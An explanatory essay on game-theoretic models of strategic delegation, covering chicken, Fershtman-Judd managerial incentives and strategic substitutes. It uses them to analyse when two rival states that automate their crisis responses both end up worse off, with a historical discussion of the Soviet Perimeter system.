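# When mutual automation of crisis responses leaves both rival states worse off

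## What it means for two rival states to automate their crisis responses

An automated crisis response is a procedure that a state sets before a crisis and that then determines its action without a further human decision. Governments consider these automated rules partly for speed and partly to ensure a reply even if an attack kills the people who would order it. They also have a strategic motive, since a rival that knows nobody can call off the response may back down. But the rival can reason the same way, and automation that helps either state when it acts alone may leave both worse off when both adopt it.

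Suppose two states, North and South, both claim a strait. When their warships meet there, each government must decide whether to stand firm or give way. North's navy now proposes a fleet of uncrewed patrol boats that would hold the channel and fire on any Southern warship that did not leave, without asking an officer and with no quick way to call the boats back. South's navy has drawn up the same proposal. If only one state deployed the boats, and the other's captains believed they would fire, those captains would keep out and the first state would win the dispute without a shot.

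### The game in two stages

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Those making the choices are called players. Here they are the two states, each modeled as a single decision-maker. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, counting everything, including ships, lives, prestige and control of the water. The table gives invented payoffs for one meeting in the strait, with North's payoff first in each cell.

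| | South gives way | South stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **North gives way** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **North stands firm** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A player's best reply is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. North's best reply is to give way if South stands firm, for a payoff of 1 rather than 0, and to stand firm if South gives way, for a payoff of 4 rather than 3. The same holds for South. Game theorists call this pattern chicken.

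A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither player gains by changing course alone. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces its use as a general solution for games to a 1951 paper by John Nash. The strait example has two obvious equilibria, in which one state stands firm and the other gives way. It also has an equilibrium in which both states are unpredictable. Suppose South stands firm half the time. North then averages 2 by giving way (half of 3 plus half of 1) and also 2 by standing firm (half of 4 plus half of 0), so it does no worse by being unpredictable too. In that equilibrium, each state stands firm half the time and expects 2, and one meeting in four ends in shooting.

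The no-automation benchmark is the equilibrium of the crisis when both states decide for themselves. The crisis has three equilibria, so the analyst has to choose one. The unpredictable equilibrium is the natural choice for two similar states with no settled habit about who yields, and it sets the benchmark at 2 each. An analyst who thought that North always prevails in the strait would instead set the benchmark at 4 for North and 1 for its rival, and would reach different conclusions about who loses from automation.

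Automation adds a step before the crisis. At this delegation stage, each state either installs a rule or keeps human choice, without knowing what the other will do. Each then sees what the other has installed. At the crisis stage, each state responds through its rule, or through humans if it installed none. An unconditional rule takes the same action whatever the rival does. The patrol boats follow such a rule, since they always stand firm.

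One solves a game of this kind by backward induction, first working out what would happen at the last stage after every possible combination of earlier choices, then asking what players who know these outcomes would choose at the start. At the last stage in the strait, each state expects 2 if neither has automated. If only North has, South's government gives way because it faces an opponent that will certainly stand firm, so South gets 1 and North gets 4. If both have, the boats fight and each state gets 0.

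At the delegation stage, if North expects South to keep human choice, installing the boats raises North's payoff from 2 to 4. If North expects South to install boats, North does better to refrain, since it gets 1 instead of 0. The decision to automate is therefore itself a game of chicken, with three equilibria. In two of them, one state automates and takes the strait, while the other does not automate. In the third, neither state can tell what the other will do, and each automates with probability two-thirds. Each state's expected payoff is then 4/3, less than the 2 it gets in the no-automation benchmark, and the chance of shooting rises from a quarter to nearly a half. This third equilibrium is a mutual loss, meaning an equilibrium of the delegation stage in which both states get less than in the benchmark.

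Each state's choice to automate is a best reply given its uncertainty about the other, so neither has made a mistake. Both would prefer that no one had invented the boats, but neither can restore that situation by giving up its own.

### Why limiting one's own freedom can pay

North can gain from giving up an option only because of how South reacts. The boats add nothing to what North can do, since its government could always have ordered ships to stand firm, and they take away its ability to withdraw. While North's government still decides, South knows that North would rather give way than fight, and can hope that it will. The boats will not give way, so South can no longer hope for that. Handing a decision to an agent or rule whose aims differ from one's own, in order to change what a rival does, is called strategic delegation.

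The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), where he argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The essay became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he later recalled having the idea in graduate school, while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory rather than the book itself, and thinking of it as "the idea of commitment".

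In one of the essay's examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows that the buyer would pay more, and so has little reason to believe a refusal. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price is above $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than $21,000, which is more than the house is worth, so the buyer really would refuse it. The seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

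A party can also commit itself by bargaining through an agent. Schelling observed that it can give the agent instructions that are hard or impossible to change, and let the other party see this. An automated rule looks like an extreme case of such an agent. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) make this connection for nuclear threats. They argue that a leader who hands launch authority to a computer ties his or her hands more literally than a speech or a treaty could, because the computer will carry out the threat even when doing so is irrational, unless someone has programmed it otherwise.

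The rival need not wait while a state commits itself. Schelling imagined a culture in which everybody accepts the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. The first firm offer wins there, because the other side can only accept or refuse it. He then supposed that the parties bargain by post. An offer binds its sender when signed, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives, and may by then have signed an incompatible offer. In that case there is no sale, even though either party's offer would have won had the other been slower.

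North and South are in the same position as the letter-writers, because each orders its boats before it knows what the other has ordered. If North had finished its fleet a year earlier and shown it to South, backward induction would give a different result. South would see that a second fleet meant certain fighting, so it would keep its own crews and yield. That would be bad for South but good for North. Whether both states end up worse off therefore depends largely on whether one can automate first and let the other see that it has.

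### Three meanings of "worse off"

The claim that automation leaves both states worse off can mean that each gets less than it would have without automation, such as 4/3 instead of 2. It can also mean that each gets less than it could have if the two had cooperated, which in the strait is 3 each, if both give way. Or it can mean that the result looks bad in hindsight, as when two fleets of boats are shooting at each other and both governments regret what they bought.

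From here on, "worse off" means worse off than the benchmark, because only that comparison isolates the effect of automation. A comparison with the best joint outcome does not, since the human governments in the strait already fall short of it, expecting 2 where 3 was possible. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024), which studies people delegating to machines that then interact, measures losses from the joint optimum. It proves that the shortfall can be arbitrarily large even when every machine shares its owner's aims perfectly and plays without error. Such a machine plays as a perfectly rational owner would have played, so the shortfall comes from the situation and would exist without the machine.

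Hindsight also misleads because one meeting in four ends in shooting even when humans are in charge. A single disaster after automation is therefore weak evidence that automation did harm, as a run of quiet years is that it did not. Automation should be judged by what each state could expect when it chose its rule. Both states must also lose by it. If only North automates and South drops from 2 to 1, South is worse off but North is better off.

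### What the basic model assumes

The arithmetic of the strait depends on three assumptions about the rule.

1. **It is visible.** The rival must know about the rule, and believe in it, before the crisis. A secret fleet would earn North 2, exactly what it had before, because South would go on standing firm half the time. Schelling called a commitment that the other side cannot see or understand a needless surrender of flexibility.
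2. **Nobody can revoke it in time.** If North can recall the boats within the hour, South can stand firm and wait for the recall. The house buyer's bet has the same weakness, since the seller may find the third party and pay for the buyer's release.
3. **It works as designed.** The boats fire when they should and at no other time. A fleet that fails to fire gives South a reason to test it, and one that fires at a fishing boat can start the fight that it was supposed to make unnecessary. Schwartz and Horowitz give malfunction and hacking as reasons why most leaders would hesitate to automate nuclear use.

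It is harder to say whether present military systems satisfy these assumptions, but during the Cold War the Soviet Union considered a rule very close to the one in the model. Soviet planners feared that an American strike would kill the leadership before it could order retaliation. Part of their answer was Perimeter, a set of command missiles that would carry the launch order directly to the surviving silos, bypassing the rest of the chain of command. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand. Accounts differ on how far it could run without people. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described a system that the general staff would switch on, after which a small team carried out mechanical steps and everything else was automatic. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, went further in a 1992 interview that Hines, Mishulovich and Shull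 (1995) published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. He said that light, radioactivity and overpressure would trigger the command missiles without anyone pushing a button, and that the system was off except in a crisis. Nine months later Viktor Surikov, who said that he and his subordinates had designed the trigger, told Hines and colleagues that Marshal Akhromeev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice and that it "was never realized".

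Surikov's version fits better with the documents. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reports that in the 1980s Soviet officials discussed switching on a fully automatic mode in a period of threat and telling the adversary, presumably to discourage an attack on the leadership. That would have been a visible rule in the model's sense. The idea lacked support among top leaders, and the system never operated in that mode. Moscow also did not try to explain its command procedures to Washington. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, reports that information about Perimeter stayed top secret for many years, and that the commander of the rocket forces confirmed in a 2011 newspaper interview that it existed and was on duty. The argument over how much the system depends on people has since revived. Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could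 a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, cites one of the system's developers, who says that after modernisation it can proceed without a final human decision once someone has activated it in the relevant mode. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, accepts that Russia has substantially upgraded a command post in the Urals but sees nothing to suggest that the basic principles have changed. Perimeter also differs from the patrol boats in purpose, since its designers wanted to guarantee retaliation after an attack, not to make a rival yield in a dispute.

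Few of the theorists who worked out the formal results had machines in mind. Fershtman and Judd's 1987 model, the starting point for much of this work, concerns firms whose owners delegate to managers, and most of the other results concern negotiators or political leaders. Research on AI agents has so far left much of this gap open. Sourbut and colleagues note that their setting resembles strategic delegation, but they do not focus on how owners respond to each other's choice of agent, which is what the delegation stage consists of. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists inefficient outcomes and rigid or mistaken commitments among the dangers when AI agents interact, but it does not solve a model of two states choosing rules. Applying a theorem about managers to automated patrol boats is therefore an inference that needs checking each time, because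 a boat does not respond to pay or resign as a manager can, and it may mistake a trawler for a frigate.

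## The Fershtman–Judd model of two firms and their managers

The standard model of strategic delegation comes from economics. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, used it to help explain why companies reward managers for sales when their owners care only about profit. An owner can gain from a manager who chases sales, because a competitor that expects aggressive selling will produce less. When both owners do this, both earn less than if they had told their managers to pursue profit. This happens even though each owner correctly foresees what the other will do, whereas the mutual loss in the strait came from uncertainty about whether the other state would automate.

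### Owners choose incentives, then managers choose quantities

Two firms make the same product. Firm 1 produces q₁ units, firm 2 produces q₂, and Q is the total. The market price is

p = a − bQ,

so it falls by b with every extra unit that either firm sells. Each unit costs c to make, and firm 1's profit is (p − c)q₁. Economists call this kind of market, in which firms choose quantities at the same time, Cournot competition.

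At the delegation stage, each owner chooses a weight α that the manager must put on profit, with the rest of the weight on sales revenue. Firm 1's manager then tries to make this as large as possible:

α₁(p − c)q₁ + (1 − α₁)pq₁ = (p − α₁c)q₁.

As the right-hand side shows, a manager with α = 1 pursues profit exactly as the owner would. A manager with a lower α ignores part of the cost and behaves like a profit-seeker with lower production costs. If a unit costs 15 and α is 0.8, the manager acts as if it cost 12.

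Both managers learn both weights before they choose their quantities. Backward induction starts with that choice. If firm 2 produces q₂, the best reply of firm 1's manager is

q₁ = (a − α₁c − bq₂) / 2b.

For every extra unit that firm 2 makes, firm 1's manager makes half a unit less. A lower α₁ does not change that slope. It raises the manager's output by the same amount whatever firm 2 does, which on a graph shifts the whole best-reply line outward. When both managers are on their best replies, firm 1 produces

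q₁ = (a − 2α₁c + α₂c) / 3b,

and the same formula with the numbers swapped gives q₂. By lowering α₁, owner 1 therefore raises its own firm's output and cuts the rival's by half as much.

The owners anticipate this and choose the weights that maximise their own profits. Owner 1's best choice is α₁ = (6c − a − α₂c) / 4c. In the only equilibrium, both weights equal 1 − (a − c)/5c, which is below one, so both managers overvalue sales. Each firm's output rises from (a − c)/3b without delegation to 2(a − c)/5b, and its profit falls from (a − c)²/9b to 2(a − c)²/25b, a loss of 28 percent whatever the values of a, b and c.

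### Why both owners lose

When a = 30, c = 15 and b = 1, and both managers pursue profit alone, each firm makes 5 units, the price is 20, and each owner earns 25.

Suppose firm 1 made 6 units and firm 2 stayed at 5. The price would drop to 19 and owner 1 would earn 24, which is worse. But if firm 2 knew that firm 1 would make 6, it would cut its own output to 4.5, and owner 1 would earn 27. The gain comes entirely from firm 2's cut. Owner 1 does best with an output of 7.5, to which firm 2 responds by making 3.75. The profits are then 28.1 for owner 1 and 14.1 for owner 2.

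Owner 1 could not make firm 2 cut back to 3.75 just by announcing an output of 7.5, because firm 2 knows that a profit-seeking firm 1 would then want to make only about 5.6 units. A manager with a weight of 0.75, however, would want to make 7.5. The lone delegating owner thus gets the output of a Stackelberg leader, a firm that commits to its quantity before its rival chooses, as Mujumdar and Pal explain in *Strategic Managerial Incentives in a Two Period Cournot Duopoly*. The owner gets this output even though both managers choose at the same time.

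If both owners reward sales, each manager has a weight of 0.8 and makes 6 units. The price falls to 18 and each owner earns 18. The full set of profits, with owner 1's first, is:

| | Owner 2 rewards profit only | Owner 2 also rewards sales |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner 1 rewards profit only** | 25, 25 | 14.1, 28.1 |
| **Owner 1 also rewards sales** | 28.1, 14.1 | 18, 18 |

Owner 1 earns more by rewarding sales, both when owner 2 does not (28.1 against 25) and when owner 2 does (18 against 14.1). The same is true for owner 2. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because each owner does better by rewarding sales whatever the other does, yet both would earn more if neither did (25 each) than if both did (18 each). Lambertini and Trombetta (1998), in *Delegation and Firms' Ability to Collude*, give general formulas for the profits in this table and also describe the game as a prisoner's dilemma.

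The benchmark is a profit of 25 each, and each firm earns 7 less when both owners choose aggressive managers. Unlike in the strait example, these figures don't depend on picking one of several equilibria, because the market has only one equilibrium without delegation and the table has only one with it. An owner also does better to match an aggressive rival than to give way, whereas a state in the strait did better to hold back if it expected its rival to automate. Two aggressive managers do less damage to each other than two fleets of boats, because each still cuts output when the other raises it, and the price stays above cost.

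The table simplifies the original model, in which owners can choose any weight and the best choice depends on the rival's. The best weight is 0.75 against a profit-seeking manager and 0.8 against a manager whose weight is 0.8. Some reward for sales is still better than none. If an owner switched to rewarding profit alone while the rival stayed at 0.8, that owner would earn 16 instead of 18.

Owners who face the same choice many times have more reason for restraint. Each can reward profit alone for as long as the other does, and reward sales forever after the first breach. In the example, a breach raises the owner's profit by 3.1 once and lowers it by 7 in every later period. Lambertini and Trombetta calculate that restraint can hold if owners value the next period's profit at no less than 25/81, or about 31 percent, of this period's. States that expect to meet in only one grave crisis, or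 doubt that they would survive it, have less to lose from a breach.

### Parallel work and other kinds of bonus

John Vickers had reached the same result in 1985, in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm*. The managers in his model pursue profit plus a bonus for each unit sold. Lambertini and Trombetta show that this is the same model in different notation, with the bonus equal to (1 − α)c. In the example, a bonus of 3 per unit is equivalent to a weight of 0.8. Sklivas also let owners choose incentives in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (1987), and found that firms choosing quantities end up closer to perfect competition, in which rivalry drives the price down to cost.

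*Managerial delegation theory revisited*, by Fanti, Gori and Sodini, reviews later models in which owners reward managers for beating the rival's profit or for winning market share instead of for sales, and the owners still face a prisoner's dilemma. When each manager can bargain with the owner over the bonus, the paper finds that owners may choose not to delegate in this way at all. States that automate could not count on this way out, because a state does not bargain with its software.

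### When firms compete in prices

Fershtman and Judd also studied firms that sell similar but not identical products and compete by setting prices. In this case the result reverses, and owners choose a weight above one. Managers then treat costs as higher than they are and charge more than they would if they sought only profit, and both firms gain.

In an invented example, each unit still costs 15, and each firm sells 48 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. If both managers pursue profit, each firm charges 26, sells 22 units and earns 242. If owner 1 instead chooses a weight of 1.1, manager 1 acts as if a unit cost 16.5 and raises the price. This increases demand for firm 2's product, so manager 2 also raises the price a little to earn more on the extra sales. The profits become about 243 for owner 1 and 251 for owner 2. If both owners choose 1.1, both firms charge 27 and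 earn 252. As before, the new incentive raises an owner's profit whatever the other owner does, but this time both owners end up earning more than the benchmark of 242.

The two markets differ in the slope of the firms' best replies. In both, the aggressive move, producing more or charging less, hurts the rival. When firms choose quantities, best replies slope downward. A firm that expects its rival to produce more will produce less, so each owner wants an aggressive manager. When firms choose prices, best replies slope upward. A firm that expects its rival to cut prices will cut its own, so hiring an aggressive manager would start a price war, while hiring a soft one leads the rival to be softer too. Economists call the quantities in the first market strategic substitutes and the prices in the second strategic complements.

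Owners in both markets want their rivals to be less aggressive, and they give their own managers whatever incentive achieves this. Both owners lose if that incentive is toughness, because each one's tough manager harms the other firm, but both gain if it is softness. Sklivas found the same contrast, with price-setting firms moving closer to collusion. Whether two states in a crisis resemble the first market or the second therefore matters as much as whether they automate.

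### If owners can order a fixed quantity

Fershtman and Judd qualified their result. In the basic model, an owner can only choose how to weigh profit against sales. Suppose instead that each owner can order the manager to make 5 units whatever the rival does, and that both do so. Owner 1 then cannot gain by looking tough, because firm 2's manager will make 5 units regardless, and the most profitable reply to 5 is also 5. Without uncertainty, the ordinary outcome, in which each owner earns 25, is therefore also an equilibrium. In the terms used for the strait, each owner has installed an unconditional rule, so neither can hope to make the rival retreat.

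Uncertainty makes such orders unattractive. Suppose a, the strength of demand, is equally likely to be 24 or 36, and the managers learn which before they produce. Two firms ordered to make 5 units each still earn 25 each on average, but they sell at a loss when demand is weak. If owner 1 lets a profit-seeking manager adapt while firm 2 remains at 5, the manager makes 2 units when demand is weak and 8 when it is strong, and owner 1 earns 34 on average. Owner 2 has the same reason to drop its order.

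But a manager who can adapt to demand can also adapt to the other firm, and so can be induced to cut output. Both owners then have a reason to reward sales again. With weights of 0.8 they earn 22 each on average, against 29 if both had adaptable managers who pursued only profit, so the loss is again 7. States may face the same problem. A government that cannot list in advance every way a crisis might unfold will want a rule that responds to circumstances, including the rival's behavior, and the rival can try to exploit that response.

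Fershtman and Judd found that uncertainty about the firms' costs reduces the distortion in managers' incentives, while correlation between the two firms' costs increases it. Uncertainty reduces the distortion partly because a manager who ignores a fifth of the cost overproduces most when costs are high, which is when extra output is worth least to the owner.

The order of moves also affects whether both owners lose from delegation. In *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2011) let the managers choose quantities one after another, with each seeing the earlier choices. With two firms, only the owner whose manager moves second rewards sales. In the example with a = 30, delegation cuts the first firm's profit from 28.1 to 12.5 and raises the second firm's from 14.1 to 18.75, so only the first owner loses. Mujumdar and Pal found similarly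 lopsided results when firms produce over two periods and can watch each other's progress. If costs stay level or fall moderately, one owner may reward only profit while the other rewards only sales.

All these versions assume that the rival sees the contract. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos cite a 1991 proof by Michael Katz that delegation has no value if rivals cannot observe it. They also cite later work by Fershtman and Ehud Kalai in which delegation regains some value if rivals have a chance of observing it accurately. Contracts that depend on the rival's contract make more outcomes possible, including cooperative ones.

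### From firms to states

States have used such incentives in trade. Irwin (1991), in *Mercantilism as Strategic Trade Policy*, studied the rivalry between the English and Dutch East India companies in the early seventeenth century. The Dutch government wrote incentives into its company's monopoly charter that led managers to pursue a higher volume of trade rather than profit alone. The English company's managers had no such incentives. The quantity model suits this setting well because each company had to decide how many ships to send home within a short sailing season without knowing the other's number. Irwin fitted the model to data from the pepper trade around 1620 and found that the incentives gave the Dutch higher profits than pure profit-seeking would have.

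This corresponds to the case in which one owner delegates and the other does not. From 1615 to 1625 the Dutch brought home 65 ships to England's 35, close to the simple model's two-to-one output ratio. The match is weak evidence for the model, because the Dutch were also seizing English ships and signing monopoly contracts with spice producers, and Irwin attributes their eventual dominance of the region's trade to territorial control. The extra profit is also calculated from the fitted model, since nobody could observe the same company without its charter.

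For the case in which both states act, Irwin turns to a 1985 model by James Brander and Barbara Spencer, in which governments subsidise exporters that compete in quantities. A government that subsidises alone can gain, because the foreign firm cuts its output. If all governments subsidise, they would all be better off without the subsidies. A year later, Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman showed that a government does better to tax its own firm when the exporters compete in prices. Fershtman and Judd found the same reversal for managers.

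The 28 percent loss does not carry over to crises, because it depends on straight-line demand and constant costs, but the model's reasoning might still apply. If each state presses less when it expects more pressure from its rival, each has a reason to install a rule tougher than its own interests justify, and two such rules can leave both worse off. The table matches the parts of a crisis to the parts of the model.

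| In the model | In a crisis | Where the translation is loose |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner** | State | An owner has one aim, profit. A government contains people who disagree about what a dispute is worth. |
| **Manager** whose pay rewards sales | Automated rule with some degree of toughness | A manager adapts to what the other firm does. A rule adapts only as far as its designers provided for, and the patrol boats in the strait do not adapt at all. A rule can also malfunction. |
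| **Quantity** | Pressure, such as the number of ships sent or how readily they fire | A firm can add one unit at a time, and the price falls smoothly. A little more pressure can turn a standoff into a war. |
| **Profit** | Crisis payoff | Owners can count profit, while the value of prestige or lives is a judgment. When both firms in the first example overproduce, the owners lose 14 between them but buyers gain 22. A crisis may have no one in the buyers' place. |

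## How the rival's reaction decides whether tougher rules hurt both

In most crises, a state can choose how much pressure to apply, not just whether to stand firm or give way. It can send two ships or ten, and its rule can lean a little or a lot towards escalation. Suppose the rival's pressure hurts the state. If the rival eases off in response to more pressure, the state gains from a rule tougher than one that matches its own interests. If the rival responds with more pressure, the state gains from a softer rule. The first case resembles competition between firms that choose quantities, and the second resembles competition between firms that choose prices.

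### A crisis with graded pressure

The following game is an invented illustration, built to be as simple as the market model. North and South choose levels of pressure, x₁ and x₂. North's payoff is

u₁ = x₁ − ½x₁² − s·x₁·x₂ − h·x₂,

and South's is the same with the numbers swapped. According to the first two terms, pressure brings North something, but each extra unit brings less than the one before. The last term is the harm that South's pressure does whatever North is doing, at a rate of h per unit.

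The middle term makes each state's choice depend on the other's. If s is positive, South's pressure makes North's less worthwhile, perhaps because a collision is more likely when both fleets are in the channel. If s is negative, it makes North's more worthwhile, perhaps because North fears being caught unprepared. In the calculations below, s lies between −1 and 1, so that reactions to reactions die away instead of growing without limit.

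A human government in North picks the pressure that maximises u₁, which is x₁ = 1 − s·x₂. An automated rule maximises u₁ + t₁x₁ instead, where t₁ is its toughness. Its best reply is

x₁ = 1 + t₁ − s·x₂.

Toughness therefore raises North's pressure by the same amount whatever South does, just as a reward for sales raised a manager's output. When both states are on their best replies,

x₁ = (1 − s + t₁ − s·t₂) / (1 − s²).

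When North adds one unit of toughness, its own pressure rises by 1/(1 − s²) and South's changes by −s/(1 − s²). South therefore reduces its pressure by s for each unit of pressure North adds, or increases it if s is negative.

At the delegation stage, North weighs the cost of a slightly tougher rule against the gain. The cost is that the rule presses harder than North would like. At toughness t₁, the last unit of pressure costs North t₁ more than it brings in directly. The gain comes from South's reaction. Each unit by which South eases off is worth s·x₁ + h to North, and South eases off by s units. North's best toughness is where the two are equal:

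t₁ = s(s·x₁ + h).

The bracket measures how much South's pressure hurts North, and the s in front of it measures how far South backs off. As long as South's pressure hurts, North wants a tough rule if s is positive and a soft one if s is negative. If s is zero, South does not react, and North can do no better than a rule that matches North's aims.

That last case is unusual. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, showed that in almost every game, some distortion of a player's aims benefits that player. A Princeton teaching note, *Strategic Commitment in Two-Stage Games*, derives the general version of the formula for any commitment the rival can see. The strategic gain is the product of the harm the rival's action does, the slope of the rival's reaction, and the amount the commitment shifts one's own behavior.

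### When the rival eases off

When s and h are both 0.5 and neither state automates, each exerts pressure of two-thirds and gets a payoff of −0.11, slightly worse than the zero it would get if neither exerted any pressure.

| | North's toughness | North's pressure | South's pressure | North's payoff | South's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither automates** | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
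| **Only North automates** | 0.625 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.72 |
| **Both automate** | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When only North automates, it more than doubles its pressure. South cuts its own to 0.25, and North ends up better off than if there had been no crisis. When both automate, neither gets the retreat it hoped for. Each exerts 50% more pressure than in the benchmark and loses 0.39.

If South removed its rule while North's stayed at 0.5, South's payoff would fall from −0.5 to −0.61, because North would press even harder. This is therefore the same kind of mutual loss that the firms suffered, and it requires no uncertainty or error. In this game, both states lose whenever s is between 0 and 1 and h is not negative, though the size of the loss varies.

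### When the rival presses back

Now let s be −0.5 and h be 1.5, so that each state responds to the other's pressure by exerting more of its own, and the other's pressure hurts it more. Without automation, each state exerts pressure of 2 and gets a payoff of −1.

| | North's toughness | North's pressure | South's pressure | North's payoff | South's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither automates** | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
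| **Only North automates** | −0.375 | 1.5 | 1.75 | −0.94 | −0.72 |
| **Both automate** | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

North's best rule here is softer than its own judgment. When North cuts its pressure by 0.5, South feels less threatened and cuts its own by 0.25, and North gains more from South's cut than it loses by holding back. South gains even more than North because it benefits from North's restraint while holding back less itself. When both adopt soft rules, they halve the pressure and each state's loss from the crisis.

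This model does not support the idea that states would choose tough rules for strategic advantage in a spiral, where fast automated systems answer each other's moves and escalate a crisis before anyone can intervene. If North alone installed a rule with toughness 0.5, its payoff would drop from −1 to −1.28. If both states did, each would get −1.5. Two tough systems in a spiral would do great damage, but the states would need another reason to install them, such as speed or a guarantee of retaliation. They might also misjudge how the rival would react, or the rules might not work as designed.

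Soft rules would lose their benefit if they were secret, as managers' contracts do, and may lose it even if they are only slightly hard for the rival to observe. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games commitment loses its value if the other player must spend a little money or effort to observe it, although the value returns when players are not fully rational.

The form of the rule matters too. In *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (2022), players commit by treating similar payoffs as equal, without leaning towards one action. With strategic complements, the result matches that of the soft rules above, since behavior moves in the direction that benefits the players. With strategic substitutes, the result can differ from the first table. When both players depart from their ordinary best replies, each does so in the direction that helps the other, because the commitment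 works as a threat to respond if the other misbehaves. A rule that simply adds a taste for pressure can be expected to produce a mutual loss, but rules that threaten a response need separate treatment.

### Fudenberg and Tirole's four strategies

Economists had worked out this logic for business investments before Fershtman and Judd applied it to managers. The terms strategic substitutes and strategic complements come from Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer's *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1985), which studies how a firm's actions in one market change its competitors' behavior in another. Fudenberg and Tirole's *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look* (1984) classified the investments a firm might make before a competitor arrives. An investment can make the firm tougher, as a cheaper production process does, or softer. The competitor can respond to toughness by backing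 off or by fighting harder. Together these possibilities give four strategies, and the table adds an invented military counterpart for each.

| | The investment makes its owner tougher | The investment makes its owner softer |
|---|---|---|
| **The rival backs off under pressure** | *Top dog*: invest heavily, to be tough. A navy buys boats that will not leave the channel. | *Lean and hungry*: invest little, to stay tough. A navy refuses to build a waiting period into its boats. |
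| **The rival presses back** | *Puppy dog*: invest little, to stay soft. A navy leaves the boats unbuilt. | *Fat cat*: invest heavily, to be soft. A navy builds in a long waiting period and shows it to the rival. |

These recommendations assume that the competitor will be in the market regardless of what the firm does. The Nobel Prize website's survey of Tirole's work (2018) describes what changes if the firm can keep the competitor out. If an established firm accepts that a newcomer will arrive and compete with it on price, it should invest less than usual in cutting its costs, because low costs would set off a price war. If it would rather have the market to itself, it may do better to cut its costs so far that the newcomer could not make a profit and stays away.

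In crises, this is an exception to the rule about spirals. A state might install a tough rule even against a rival that would press back, in the hope of keeping the rival out of the dispute altogether. The risk is considerable, because if the rival enters anyway, the state is left with a tough rule in the crisis where toughness hurts it most.

The classification also assumes that the investment changes how its owner behaves but has no direct effect on how the competitor reacts. Von Ungern-Sternberg's *A Note on Fat Cats and Puppy Dogs* calls this assumption very restrictive. It holds in the graded-pressure game, because North's toughness does not appear in South's best reply, but it can easily fail in a dispute over territory.

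### What makes a rival back off

So far the sign of s has been an assumption. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, derive it from features of the dispute. In their model, two states hold shares of a contested territory, and each decides whether to challenge the existing division. A challenge is an irrevocable order to the army to cross the dividing line and occupy a stated share. If neither state challenges, the division stands. If both do, they fight, and the winner takes the whole territory. If only one does, the other can concede what the challenger has claimed or fight for it.

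Baliga and Sjöström give the border between China and India as an example of a double challenge. Both armies began pushing into largely unoccupied mountains in 1958 and 1959. Neither government wanted a war, but once committed, neither could back down, and they fought one in 1962.

Two quantities determine how the states react to each other. The cost of conflict is what a state loses by fighting, whoever wins. The first-mover advantage is how much a challenger's chance of victory rises when the other state has not also moved. A challenger claims the most that its rival would concede to avoid a fight, so it can claim more when the cost of conflict is higher.

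Each state also bears a private cost of challenging, such as sanctions or lost goodwill, which the other cannot observe. With enough uncertainty about these costs, the model has only one equilibrium, so the analyst does not have to choose among several, as was necessary in the strait case. In that equilibrium, each state challenges if its private cost is below a certain level.

Challenges are substitutes if a state gains less by challenging when its rival also challenges, and complements if it gains more. The figures below are invented but follow the model's rules. The states are equally strong and each holds half the territory. The value of a share is its square root, so all the territory is worth 1 and half of it about 0.71. The gains leave out the private cost of challenging, which is the same in both columns.

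| Cost of conflict | First-mover advantage | Gain if the rival also challenges | Gain if the rival does not | Challenges are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | substitutes |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.29 | complements |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | substitutes |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.29 | substitutes |

In the top row, a state gains nothing by meeting a challenge with a challenge, because yielding to the rival's claim leaves it exactly as well off as fighting would. It does gain by challenging a passive rival. States in this position challenge rivals they expect to hold back, as in the game of chicken.

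The second row adds a large first-mover advantage. A state that waits while its rival challenges would now lose a fight 85 percent of the time, so it would have to concede almost everything. Challenging too restores even odds, which is worth 0.35. Challenging a passive rival is worth only 0.29, because extra land matters less to a state that already has plenty. A state therefore now has more reason to challenge when it expects its rival to challenge than when it expects its rival to stay passive.

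Baliga and Sjöström prove the pattern for equal states in general. Challenges are substitutes if moving first brings no military advantage, or if the cost of conflict is high enough (above about 0.21 in this example). They are complements only if the cost is low and the first-mover advantage is large (above about 0.29 when the cost is 0.1). The result also depends on states valuing the land they have more than the land they might gain. If the prize is nearly indivisible, for instance because national prestige depends on holding all of it, challenges are substitutes whatever the first-mover advantage. A narrow strait that only one navy can control is nearly indivisible, which fits the chicken payoffs in the opening example.

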